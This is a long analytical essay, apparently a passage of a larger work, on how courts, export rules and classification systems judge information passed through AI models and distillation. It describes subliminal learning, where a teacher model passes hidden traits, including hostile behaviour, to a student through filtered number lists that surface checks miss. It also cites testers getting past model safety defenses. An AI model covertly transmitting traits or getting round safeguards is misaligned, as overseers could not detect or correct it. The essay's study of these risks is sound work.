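The best-known dispute of this kind between AI developers ended before the court had to decide whether anyone had used a secret. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that OpenAI had poached xAI engineers to obtain confidential information, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026), she wrote that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI. Schrager reports in *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* that she also found no evidence that the employees had used the secrets at OpenAI.

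xAI tried again with a narrower claim about a presentation that one of its former engineers, Xuechen Li, gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. It said that OpenAI wanted to learn about the training methods behind its Grok 4 model. Lin dismissed this version on June 15, without permission to amend it. As Stempel (2026), in *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, explains, she considered it routine to ask candidates about their past work. She would not infer from such questions that OpenAI had pushed Li to reveal anything confidential, or that its engineers knew he might have. OpenAI says that Li never worked for it and that it never acquired xAI's secrets. Li, whom xAI is suing separately, denies wrongdoing.

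Lin found that xAI's complaint described, at most, the passive receipt of information, which is not misappropriation under the federal statute (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*). Mondaq's *xAI v. OpenAI motion to dismiss granted* connects her earlier ruling with a 2010 California decision that possessing a secret without using it is not enough. The American Law Institute, however, treats a company as a wrongdoer if it knowingly accepts a secret from someone who is breaking a confidence. xAI's complaint therefore lacked evidence of both what OpenAI knew and what it did.

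xAI gave notice of an appeal in July, and OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay more than $1 million of OpenAI's legal costs. In its opening brief to the Ninth Circuit, filed in August, xAI argued that the ruling sets "an impossibly high bar" for such claims, as MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026) reports. No decision on the appeal had appeared by early December.

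### Why use is harder to infer for AI models

If xAI's case had continued, xAI would have needed to connect particular files or methods to something in OpenAI's models. Beck Reed Riden argues that this may be impossible from outside the company. AI developers release new abilities all the time, so a sudden improvement is not suspicious in the way that a self-driving car built in ten weeks was. Even the developers can't fully explain how a model arrives at its answers, and a stolen training method would not leave a recognisable sentence in those answers.

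The argument from speed may also be getting weaker for software in general. In the E2E-SWE tests, AI agents built more than half of a set of real projects from written specifications alone. An expert who says a team could not have written a program in ten weeks now has to consider how much of the work such agents could have done.

Beck Reed Riden recommends that owners look for traces in a rival's products, research papers and patent applications before suing, and demand early that the rival preserve its records, which are the most important evidence. If the stolen material was used to train a model, an expert with access could compare versions of the model from before and after the material was added, as researchers do when testing for functional memorization of code. A stolen training method would be harder to detect, and the expert would probably have to rely on engineers' notes and the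 history of changes to the rival's code.

Courts have good reason not to let these lawsuits proceed too easily, because the exchange of evidence gives one AI company a view into another's most valuable work. If hiring a competitor's engineer and then releasing a better model were enough to reach that stage, nearly every leading developer could sue the others. But requiring proof of use before the trade secret's owner can see any of the defendant's records may protect a careful thief, which is essentially xAI's complaint.

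### A head start in months and money

When an owner proves use, the court has to decide what the use was worth. The American Law Institute describes four measures: the owner's losses, the user's profits, the costs the user saved, and a reasonable royalty, which is the price a willing buyer and seller would have agreed on.

Suppose the manufacturer has a secret method for curing a coating, and a rival knowingly gets it from an AI system that someone trained on stolen files. On its own, the rival would have needed 18 months of research at $200,000 a month, or $3.6 million. With the secret, it needs 5 months and $1 million, so it starts selling 13 months earlier. Each month of sales earns the rival $150,000, before development costs, and costs the manufacturer $120,000 in lost profit.

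| Measure | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's lost profit | 13 × $120,000 | $1.56 million |
| Rival's profit from selling early | 13 × $150,000 | $1.95 million |
| Rival's saved development costs | $3.6 million − $1 million | $2.6 million |
| Reasonable royalty | A price acceptable to both | $1.56–4.55 million |

The rival's total gain is $4.55 million, because it earned money sooner and spent less on research. The royalty has to fall between the $1.56 million the manufacturer would lose by agreeing and the $4.55 million that is the most the rival would pay. Under the American Law Institute's rule, the manufacturer recovers its own loss or the rival's gain, whichever is greater.

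The result depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose the rival could have bought a coated part, analysed it lawfully and copied the method in 9 months for $1.5 million. The secret then saved it only 4 months and $500,000. With $600,000 from early sales, its gain is $1.1 million, about a quarter of the first figure. A court can choose between the two baselines by looking at what the owner spent on development, how long other competitors took, and what industry experts think. The rival can also try to show that it would have been faster than most.

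The same comparison determines how long an injunction should last. It should normally end when the rival could have obtained the secret properly, which is month 18 or month 9 in the example. It should last longer only if the rival would otherwise keep an unfair head start.

### Limits on awards for avoided costs

Awards for saved development costs can be much larger than awards for lost sales, and appeals courts have differed over when to allow them. In *Epic Systems v. Tata Consultancy Services* (2020), the Seventh Circuit upheld a $140 million award for the benefit Tata got from Epic's confidential information, including avoided research and development costs. In *Syntel v. TriZetto* (2023), the Second Circuit threw out an award of about $285 million for avoided costs. TriZetto's lost profits were only about $8.5 million, its secrets had kept their value, and an injunction already prevented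 Syntel from using them again.

Suppose a court in the coating example stops the rival two months after its first sale. The manufacturer has lost $240,000 and the rival has earned $300,000, but the rival has also avoided $2.6 million of research. If the injunction is permanent, the rival still has to develop another method, so it hasn't saved that money, and making it pay the $2.6 million would give the manufacturer more than ten times its loss. If the injunction ends in month 18, the rival can go back to the stolen method without having paid for the research. The American Law Institute would have it pay the saved costs in that case.

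Deterrence is the best argument for a more generous rule. A company that expects to pay only for the few months before it gets caught may decide that stealing is worth the risk. But the federal statute already lets courts punish theft by adding up to twice the ordinary damages when it was willful and malicious.

### Distillation and the student model's gain

The recipient of an output can also be another AI model, whose developer saves time and money by training on it. In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The developer sends the teacher many questions, collects its answers, and adjusts the student until its answers are similar. The student never receives the teacher's code, training data or weights. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean popularised the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), mainly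 as a way of making large models smaller and cheaper to run.

Comparing the student's scores before and after this training would exaggerate the teacher's contribution, because other training might also have helped. A fairer measure uses a twin, a copy of the same starting model that gets the best available training without the teacher's outputs:

share of gap closed = (student's score − twin's score) ÷ (teacher's score − twin's score)

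*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives figures that allow a rough estimate of how much distillation helps. The Chinese company DeepSeek distilled its own R1 model into a smaller one by training it on R1's answers, then tested both on a mathematics contest. The smaller model scored 72.6% and R1 scored 79.8%. A second copy of the smaller model, trained by trial and error without R1's answers, scored 47.0%. Distillation therefore closed 25.6 of the 32.8 points between that copy and R1, or 78% of the gap. The exact share is uncertain because the contest had only 30 problems and the two kinds of training differed in cost, but the gain was clearly large.

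The choice of test matters as much for copied models as it did for people. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models on answers from ChatGPT. Human raters often thought the results were about as good as ChatGPT's own, but the trained models had mostly learned its style and had improved little on tasks that the training examples didn't cover. An evaluator who compared only how the answers read would have wrongly reported that ChatGPT's ability had transferred.

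The money saved is a second measure:

saved cost = cost of the cheapest lawful route to the same score − cost of distillation

Suppose distillation costs $300,000, and paying experts to write equivalent training examples would cost $2 million. If those are the only options, the saving is $1.7 million. If the developer could have reached the same score for $500,000 by distilling an open model whose licence allows it, the saving is only $200,000. Teacher models that can be lawfully distilled reduce the gain, just as lawful reverse engineering did for the coating.

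This measurement is central to a dispute between the United States and China. On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported that month. In talks in July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, according to a Reuters report from November. Reuters quoted an American official who said the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

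The official and the developers' acquaintances disagree about the baseline, which is what the Chinese companies would have achieved without the American outputs. Settling this would require training otherwise identical models without those outputs, which only the Chinese companies have the means to do. It is much easier to find out how many questions a company sent to an American model, but that number measures the company's effort rather than its model's improvement.

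### Whether outputs sold to the public can carry a trade secret

Distillation is common and not itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using outputs to build competing models. Breaking those terms may be a breach of contract, but it is less clear that it is also trade secret theft.

The rule about products favours the distiller. Someone who buys a product on the open market may take it apart and use what they learn, unless an agreement, patent or copyright prevents it. A developer sells its model's answers, so studying them looks like ordinary reverse engineering. However, the American Law Institute notes that a lease is more likely than a sale to create a duty of confidence, if both sides understand that it is for a limited purpose. Customers of an AI service never own the model, and they accept terms that limit what they may do with its answers. But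 those terms are meant to limit competition, and a company that gives the same answers to millions of people will have trouble describing them as confidential.

How the distiller gets access could matter more. Lying to an owner to obtain a secret counts as improper means, so a company that opened thousands of accounts under false names after the developer had blocked it would be in a worse position than one that bought the same answers openly.

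In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a company offered free life insurance quotes on a public website, and a hacker used a program to collect more than 40 million of them. The Eleventh Circuit held that taking so many quotes could amount to misappropriating the secret database behind them, even if each quote was public. Similarly, on a smaller scale, the quotes in output C together reveal the rule, although each price is harmless by itself.

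The comparison is imperfect because the copied quotes reproduced much of a particular database, while a student model usually learns to do what its teacher does without acquiring any identifiable document. In *WeRide*, the secret was the code, not the car's ability to change lanes. If courts apply that distinction to AI, a developer would have to show that the answers revealed something specific, such as the content of a private training set or hidden instructions. If they instead accept the model's general ability as the secret, nearly any competitor who learned from its answers could be at risk of liability.

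### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model can also acquire things from its teacher that no reader would find in the teacher's answers. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a small GPT model to love owls, then asked it only to continue lists of numbers. They removed any answer that contained something other than numbers and trained a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. After this training, the copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect.

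Teachers passed on harmful traits in the same way. One teacher had been trained to write insecure code, which can make a model give harmful answers on other subjects too. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the lists of numbers it wrote. A student trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful or hostile answers to ordinary questions nearly 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of a normal teacher.

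The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student started from different models, so the numbers did not contain a coded message that any model could read. Cloud and colleagues give a mathematical reason. Suppose both models start with the same weights, and training has moved the teacher a small distance away. If the student takes one small training step to imitate the teacher's outputs, then in the simplest case

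student's step · teacher's step = r × ‖J × teacher's step‖²

Here r is a positive number that sets the size of the student's step, and J is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. The left side is positive when the two steps point in broadly the same direction. The right side can't be negative because it contains a squared length. So the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about, and normally moves towards it.

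Unrelated outputs can pass on a liking for owls, which has no commercial value. A small experiment with images suggests that they can also pass on skills. A teacher model had learned to recognise handwritten digits. A student model with the same starting weights learned only to copy some of the teacher's extra outputs, which had nothing to do with digits, on images of random noise. The student then recognised more than half of real digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. It is not yet known whether large models can pass on a valuable skill this indirectly.

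Competing developers usually build their models from different starting weights, so this route is unlikely to explain much of what one learns from another. The risk is greater when both adapt the same open model. If one developer trains it on confidential files and publishes harmless-looking outputs, the other could in principle pick up some of the effects by training its copy on those outputs. Checking the outputs for copied words or recognisable secrets would find nothing. The transfer would appear only in a comparison between the second developer's model and an otherwise identical model that had not been trained on the outputs.

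## Export-controlled and classified information

US export law applies as soon as controlled information reaches a foreign recipient, even if the recipient never uses it. Officials therefore have to judge what the information would help someone make, whereas a court in a trade secret case can look at what a rival did with the secret.

### What the export rules cover

The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and other defense articles. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which mainly cover dual-use items, those with both civilian and military uses.

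The ITAR restrict "technical data". The regulatory definition, in eCFR's *Technical data*, covers information required for activities such as designing, making, operating, repairing or modifying a defense article. It excludes general descriptions of a system, basic marketing information, and the scientific and engineering principles that schools and universities commonly teach.

The EAR restrict "technology", which BIS defines as information necessary for developing, producing or using an item, or for related work such as repair. It can take any form, including a blueprint, a formula, a conversation, or something a visitor learns by looking at a machine.

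Many of the EAR's controls cover only "required" technology, the part "peculiarly responsible" for achieving the controlled performance. BIS gives the example of a product that needs a licence only if it runs at 400 MHz or more. With production methods A, B and C, a factory can make the product run at no more than 399 MHz. If it adds methods D and E, the product can run at 400 MHz. Only D and E are required technology, even though the factory uses all five methods.

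Suppose a manual describes the five methods, and an AI model copies out the twenty pages on A, B and C. The output overlaps heavily with the manual but contains none of the required technology. If the model instead explains D and E in two sentences of its own, a foreign engineer who has the other three methods can make the controlled product. A search for copied text would flag the first output and miss the second.

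This definition's baseline is the 399 MHz that a factory could reach without D and E. That baseline depends on the product, regardless of what the recipient already knows. An engineer who already knows D and E gains nothing from an output that explains them, so there is no functional transfer. Sending the output may still require a licence. Export law is closer to a test of functional similarity, since it depends on whether the output could be used in place of a controlled document.

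Minor details can also count. Some entries on the control list give no performance figure, such as the one for aircraft specially designed for military use. According to BIS, any technology unique to making such an aircraft is "required", however insignificant it is. A small fitting for a military aircraft could qualify even when a major advance that airliners also use does not.

The recipient's nationality and location matter most. In an example from Just Security, the same information might need no licence for a Canadian citizen in Canada but could be entirely off limits to a Russian in Russia. Giving it to a South African in the United States could count as a "deemed export", a transfer to a foreign national on American soil. These distinctions do not depend on whether the recipient can understand the information, whereas in an uplift trial a novice and an expert are very different recipients.

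### The Law Reform Institute's test

The definitions don't depend on who wrote the information, so they can apply to AI outputs. The Law Reform Institute tested models with questions covering several categories on the US Munitions List, the ITAR's list of defense articles. It assessed the answers with an ITAR expert who had previously analysed for the State Department whether particular items fell under its rules. Every model gave answers that would probably be controlled in at least one category of weapons.

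The institute has not named the categories, because doing so could show people where to look. Just Security cites research in which professional testers got past models' safety defenses more than 70% of the time, so a determined user could probably get more than the institute did with plain questions.

The result is a proof of concept and does not show how often models give controlled answers. A model would count as giving them even if it gave only one among many harmless answers. Nobody built anything from the answers, so the expert judged them only by reading them. A confident but unworkable design might have passed, and a wrong instruction is probably not "required" for making anything.

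The test also had no comparison group. A stronger version would give the expert a mix of model answers and pages from an ordinary web search, without saying which were which, and engineers could then check the technical claims. That would separate information the model added from information anyone could already find, a distinction that also matters legally.

### Published facts and new combinations

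Neither the EAR nor the ITAR restricts information that is already public, but they define "public" differently. According to eCFR's *Published*, the EAR generally exempts unclassified technology once it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting it on an open website is enough. The ITAR exempts information in the "public domain", which it defines by a list of channels. CustomsMobile's *Public domain* reproduces several, including bookstores, libraries, patents and open conferences.

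According to Export Law Blog, the State Department has in the past held that pictures on the internet were not in the public domain because the rule did not mention the internet. A model that repeats a fact from a website may therefore be safe under one set of rules but not the other.

Developers train models largely on public text, so many technical answers will only repeat published information. Just Security argues that other answers fall outside the exemptions because a model can assemble scattered facts into structured guidance, or extrapolate from them to something no source contains.

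An output that assembles published information should be treated differently from one that extrapolates beyond it. Suppose one journal has published method D and another has published method E. An output that describes both contains only published methods, and the model's developer could reasonably argue that none of it is subject to control. If only D is public and the model works out E itself, the exemption for published information is much harder to claim. An output might also explain how to make D and E work together, which could be the hardest part for an engineer even if both methods are widely available.

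The exemptions cover information that is legally public, which may include much that a recipient could not find. A paper in an open library counts as public even if no one abroad would ever come across it. A model that finds and explains the paper may save a foreign engineer a year of work without passing on anything the law restricts.

The EAR normally do not control published information, but they make an exception for certain files used to make guns. A file that is ready to load into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool to produce a firearm, or its frame or receiver, remains controlled even after someone posts it on the internet. A written description on the same website would normally count as published. The machine-ready file lets its recipient make the part with much less skill, so the exception depends on what the recipient can do with the file.

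### The exporter and foreign alternatives

A foreign user who asks a model for controlled data is the recipient, so someone else has to be the exporter. Just Security argues that the exporter is the company that built the model and gave the user access, at least when the company keeps the weights private. Civil liability is strict, so a company can be liable without intending a violation. The company would not automatically escape responsibility if a user tricked the model.

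Deciding whether a single document is controlled can take an expert hours, while a model answers in seconds and can't verify its user's residence or citizenship. Blocking every topic on the control lists would affect aerospace, manufacturing and much ordinary engineering. The problem is easier to manage inside a company, because an employer knows its employees' nationalities and can log their use of unreleased models. Universities and defense contractors already do this under technology control plans.

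Strict controls can also interfere with safety work. Many leading biosecurity experts are foreign nationals, and Lawfare argues that the rules on sharing biological information with them obstruct tests of whether AI models are dangerous.

Another objection is foreign availability. The EAR allow BIS to relax controls on an item when buyers can get something comparable from another country. If a Chinese model gives the same answer, a refusal by an American model protects little and sends the customer to a competitor. In a functional test, the recipient's baseline includes every other model they can use.

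The argument is sound where the foreign answer is as good. But the existing provisions apply case by case to specific items, and a model can produce information about thousands of them. A foreign model may describe one component correctly and another badly. To apply the argument fairly, an evaluator would have to ask both models the same questions and have experts check the answers. Just Security recommends that the government consider foreign models in this way and concentrate its enforcement on the most sensitive technologies.

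### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

Just Security's article criticised both agencies for giving no authoritative guidance on AI outputs. The Commerce Department's next major step concerned whole models. On June 12, 2026, it sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the letter covered any export of the Mythos and Fable models, including to Anthropic's foreign employees. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) describes the letter as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to leading AI models.

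The department withdrew the requirement on June 30, after the order had blocked access to the models worldwide for 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

An essay published by the Harvard Law Review points out that the letter did not mention individual outputs or identify any controlled items the models might help someone make. A user does receive the outputs a model produces for them, but BIS has previously said that potential access to information does not count as releasing it, and the outputs that worried the department did not yet exist. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* raises a related difficulty: regulators designed the rules for separate transfers of identifiable items, whereas anyone can use an online model at any time.

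Requiring a licence for the whole model avoids having to test outputs. It prevents foreign users from getting controlled designs through that model, but also from using it for recipes, translations and homework help. Neither agency appears to have published guidance since then on how to decide whether a particular answer is controlled.

### Paraphrase and derivative classification

Classified information is information the government keeps secret because its release could damage national security. An official with special authority makes the original decision to classify it. Staff who later use the information in new documents must carry the classification over, which is called derivative classification.

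The Department of Defense's *Derivative Classification*, an older set of instructions to its staff, applies this process whenever someone extracts, paraphrases or restates classified information, or generates it in a new form. Photocopying doesn't count because it requires no new classification decision. A version of output B that restated a classified rule in new words would be as secret as the original. The instructions advise care because rewording can occasionally change the classification, for instance if a summary leaves out the sensitive figure.

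Staff must work out what a new document "contains or reveals" and compare that with the markings on the source or with a classification guide, which lists the facts that are secret. They must keep a list of their sources and may not rely on memory alone. If a guide and a source document conflict on a fact, staff must follow the guide.

A model trained on classified reports would have trouble following these instructions, because it can't reliably identify which report a sentence came from. A judge with a classification guide could check the output fact by fact without finding the original document. This works much better than comparing wording, although it detects only secrets the guide covers.

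Gelbard and Hamilton, in *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification* (2025), tried to automate the decision by training models on declassified government documents to predict their original level of secrecy. Their best approach found a little over 70% of the Top Secret documents. They warn that the dataset was small and the human labels were uncertain. They also suggest giving a model access to the official guides, which would bring it closer to the procedure that people have to follow.

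### Three harmless facts that reveal a fourth

A text contains a secret if it states it in any wording, and reveals the secret if a reader can work it out from the text. The Federation of American Scientists gives the example of a visitor log at a secret facility. The log lists only names and dates, but if a visitor specializes in one narrow technology, it may reveal what the facility is working on. During the Manhattan Project, such visitors often travelled under false names.

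Sometimes only a compilation, a collection of separate facts, reveals the secret. Suppose the manufacturer wants to hide how many units it makes each month, and these facts are public:

| Fact | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| A supplier delivers 15 kg of blue pigment to the factory each month | The supplier's website |
| Each blue unit contains 30 g of the pigment | A safety leaflet |
| One unit in five is blue | A magazine interview |

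The pigment is enough for 500 blue units (15,000 ÷ 30). If these are a fifth of production, the factory makes 2,500 units a month. Working out the total requires all three facts and assumes that the factory uses all the pigment it buys. An AI system that lists the three facts in one answer has disclosed the total to anyone who can do the arithmetic, even if it never states the number 2,500.

US rules allow officials to classify compilations of this kind. NASA's regulation, which CustomsMobile's *Compilation* reproduces, permits this on two conditions. The collected facts must reveal an additional association or relationship that would itself qualify as secret, and the individual facts must not reveal it. The production total would meet the second condition.

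Arvin Quist criticized the rule in *Classification of Compilations of Information*, an analysis from the early 1990s. He argued that a collection should be unclassified if every fact in it is unclassified and the compiler has added nothing of substance. An adversary can gather the same facts, so restricting the collection costs money and makes the whole system less credible. In his view, if the facts together do reveal a secret, officials should have withheld at least one of them earlier.

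Facts that reveal nothing separately can reveal a secret in combination, as the pigment example and the mathematics of leakage both show. Quist was therefore wrong to argue that unclassified facts do no harm together because each does none alone. He also made a better argument, that officials should judge each fact by what an expert could infer from it together with everything already public. Under that approach, the first two facts about the factory could safely be published, but the company would have to withhold the third. However, the supplier and the magazine may not know that the total is secret, and the company can't recall what they have published.

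Quist accepted that a compilation can be secret if the compiler adds expert judgment, for example by selecting the reliable figures from many doubtful ones. He contrasted this with work a clerk could do. That distinction is harder to apply to AI models because one request can produce both the clerical search and the expert selection. A user who asks for the factory's likely output may not know that pigment is relevant, and choosing those three facts from thousands could be the model's main contribution.

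Quist also considered classifying any compilation that had taken substantial effort, and mentioned a Manhattan Project guideline of 15 person-years. The Yale group's 99 person-weeks in 1951 would have fallen well short. He rejected the idea because effort without expertise doesn't create new information. AI is another reason to be cautious about classifying by effort. If a model can do the work in a day and the adversary has a similar model, keeping the result secret no longer hinders the adversary much.

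### No clear stopping point

The most practical objection to the compilation rule is that nobody can say where it begins to apply. Quist cites a hypothetical case in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are secret. Officials would not know how to treat a list of 23, or of 499. Some real guides restricted any "substantially complete" inventory, which one reader might take to mean 75% and another 99%. If the staff applying a guide chose the number themselves, they would be making an original classification decision, which they have no authority to do.

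Counting items doesn't fully solve the problem. Quist tried a scale on which 100 different Confidential facts do as much damage as one Secret fact. An employee cleared only for Confidential material could then read one report with 60 such facts and another with 50, and hold Secret information without opening a Secret document.

Courts have not set a consistent limit either. In a 1982 case that Quist describes, a reporter asked for readiness ratings for all 168 of the US Army's major combat units. An Army regulation then listed the rating of a single unit as unclassified. The Army refused the request and soon afterward changed the regulation to make each rating Confidential, which is the remedy Quist recommends. A trial court ordered the Army to release the ratings, partly because different people could have requested them one at a time. The appeals court reversed the order, deferring to the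 Army's generals.

In a 1978 case, the government refused to release a list of the unclassified titles of National Security Council memoranda. The list was in chronological order, and officials said it would show foreign analysts how the president's advisers responded to world events. The court agreed, but left open a later request for the same titles in scrambled order. The list was apparently sensitive in large part because of the order of the titles, which a test of each title separately would have missed.

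FAS calls classification by compilation disputed and open to misuse because it is even more subjective than ordinary classification. A fixed limit, such as 50 silos, would be arbitrary but workable, like a speed limit. But users of an AI system can stay under any limit by asking about a few silos in each conversation or by opening several accounts. The operator would have to track what each person had already learned, and couldn't count what they had learned elsewhere.

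### Guidance for agencies that use AI

In DefenseScoop's *CDAO developing ‘classification guide’ for large language models*, Captain M. Xavier Lugo, who led the Pentagon's task force on generative AI, explained that scattered details about operations could together reveal where a unit would be and when. Analysts had faced this problem before AI, but he was concerned about how fast language models work and how much material they can draw on. He added that it might be hard to know whether a model's conclusion was true. His team was then preparing a classification guide for language models.

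The main government-wide document of 2026 concerns what people put into AI systems. It is a March 30 notice from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which sets the federal government's standards for handling classified information. ISOO banned agency staff from entering classified or other controlled information into any AI system that connects to the internet, relies on infrastructure outside the agency's control, or lacks the necessary approval. It told agencies to consult their security and technology staff about other systems.

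The notice also distinguishes open systems, which keep learning from users and their surroundings, from closed ones, whose behavior changes only when an administrator updates them. It calls closed systems largely predictable and gives models without continuous updates as an example. But most language models aren't predictable in this way, because they can give different answers to the same question even when their weights don't change.

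Banning sensitive inputs is a sensible precaution, since a model can't repeat a document it has never received, but it doesn't prevent a model from inferring a secret from public facts. The notice has no rule for that case, and it doesn't explain how derivative classification applies to a model's output. No other notice on ISOO's list up to November 2026 has AI in its title, although the list includes a 2017 notice on classification by compilation.

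The Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued separate interim guidance for intelligence agencies in November 2024. It mainly protects information about Americans, which the agencies may collect and share only under rules that the attorney general has approved. *The Collection Fallacy* (Feldman, 2026) explains how the guidance applies those rules to AI. An agency that buys a commercial model does not "collect" the model's training data if it can't access the data in its original form. An agency that trains a model further on protected data must follow its rules on querying, keeping and sharing that data, and a prompt to the model may count as a query.

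Feldman argues that these rules assume separate records in a database, and can't sensibly apply to a model that has learned patterns from millions of documents. He uses the Defense Department's version of the rules to show what would go wrong:

- **Keeping:** An agency may have to delete unevaluated information about Americans after five years. It can't reliably remove one document's influence from a model, so it might have to discard or retrain the whole model.
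- **Sharing:** Staff may receive the information only if they need it. Each user of the model might need permission to see every training document, even if the model never repeats any of them.
- **Querying:** A search must be narrow and have a written justification. A prompt makes a model generate text and doesn't retrieve a stored file.

The guidance requires compliance with these rules "where applicable", so a lenient lawyer could conclude that some don't apply to models. Feldman considers this reading possible but thinks cautious agency lawyers will reject it. He expects agencies to buy commercial models that they can't inspect, or to leave a model unchanged and attach a searchable database. The database lets an agency delete individual documents and check who may read them. It doesn't prevent compilation, because an analyst with permission to read three documents could still receive an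 answer that combines them into a secret.

He proposes exempting models from the database rules if an agency can show that they don't memorize records, if testers have tried hard to extract personal information, and if filters block such information from outputs. Restrictions would then depend on what a user sees, which would bring the law closer to the tests of use in this field. He is right that deleting a file is a very different task from deleting its influence on a model.

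However, Feldman is too confident that a properly designed model can't reproduce particular records on demand. The model trained on family doctors' notes copied long passages when given a patient's name and appointment details, much as a database would. He could answer that it lacked the safeguards he recommends, but agencies would need to prove that their own safeguards work. For instance, a filter for names and identity numbers wouldn't catch a fact that a reader could infer.

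Testing what users see is also not enough if the model might leave the agency's control. In the experiments with copyrighted books, training a model to act as an assistant hid much of the memorized text, and further training brought a large part of it back. An adversary who stole an agency's model could try the same kind of further training, so the exemption would be safer for a model that stays on a secure network than for one the agency shares with contractors or allies.

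## Choosing the baseline, the threshold and the judge

An agency that followed Feldman's proposal and restricted only what users see would still have to test the outputs. It would have to choose a baseline to compare each output with, a threshold above which an output counts as a leak, and a judge to decide. Changing any of these can reverse the verdict on the same output.

### Four baselines for one output

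Output B gives the manufacturer's whole pricing rule in new words. With it, the buyer who needs 380 units pays $3,280, whatever other sources she has. That is $292 less than she would pay if she could rely only on what she already knows. But suppose she could also search the web, with an even chance of finding a post that reveals the rule, pay a consultant $100 to work it out by collecting quotes, or ask another AI model that gives it for free.

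| What she would have used instead | Average cost without output B | Transfer from output B |
|---|---|---|
| Her own knowledge | $3,572 | $292 |
| A web search | $3,426 | $146 |
| A consultant | $3,380 | $100 |
| Another AI model | $3,280 | $0 |

All four figures are correct, so the evaluator has to choose the one that fits the purpose of the test. A developer deciding whether to refuse this buyer's question needs to know what she would do after a refusal. A court in a trade secret case would count only honest ways of learning the rule, and export law excludes published information even if the buyer would never have found it.

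The baseline should not include another leak of the same secret. Suppose two AI systems have both read the memo and both reveal the rule. If each is the baseline for the other, the measured transfer is zero for both, yet the buyer would pay $292 more if neither revealed the rule. The evaluator can avoid this by removing both systems from the baseline and measuring them together. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) gives a legal parallel. A worker breathes asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two would have caused his cancer. Each mine's operator could say that the dust from its mine made no difference, but some courts would hold all five liable.

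The result also depended on the baseline in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). In the experiment, people with a little scientific training planned simulated chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some with an AI model and some with only a search engine. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. Across the domains, the model's instructions sometimes matched those of an experienced teacher with a doctorate. But the model gave a confirmed advantage over the search engine only for radiological weapons.

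Another group planned without the model on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second. Each person's first draft was the baseline. Nobody revised a plan without the model on the second day, so any improvement could have come partly from the extra time.

### Measuring a model against its competitors

AI companies also have to choose a baseline when they decide how dangerous a new model is. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) measures how much a model helps novices beyond the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. That baseline stays the same when other companies release new models.

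Other provisions allow the baseline to move. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 considered risk relative to competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly. OpenAI's framework allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026.

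There is a reasonable case for comparing models this way. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a model adds little risk if it only repeats what people can already get cheaply elsewhere. Export law allows officials to relax some controls for the same reason. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also warns in its *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that a fixed historical baseline could handicap development, depending on what other companies do.

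The objection to using the best available model as the baseline is that every developer can excuse its own model by pointing to the others. Suppose 5% of people who attempt a dangerous task succeed with 2021 tools. Six companies then release models one after another, each raising the success rate by 2 percentage points, and each company has promised to add safeguards if its model raises the rate by 3 points. If each company compares its model with the best one already available, none has to add safeguards, even though the success rate climbs to 17%. With the 2021 tools as the baseline, safeguards would be required from the second model on, because by then the rate has risen 4 points.

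Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, warn of this kind of accumulation. They found that developers were inconsistent about which baseline they used, and Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, still list the problem as unsolved. The decline could also be sudden. If one company drops its safeguards and the others are allowed to match it, the least careful developer sets the standard for all. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival slows this but doesn't stop it, because OpenAI could keep the promise and still lower its safeguards whenever its rival does.

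Williams and colleagues point out that, even for a single decision, the excuse works only if attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. The excuse also fails for harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice. And a company can rarely check a competitor's safeguards from outside.

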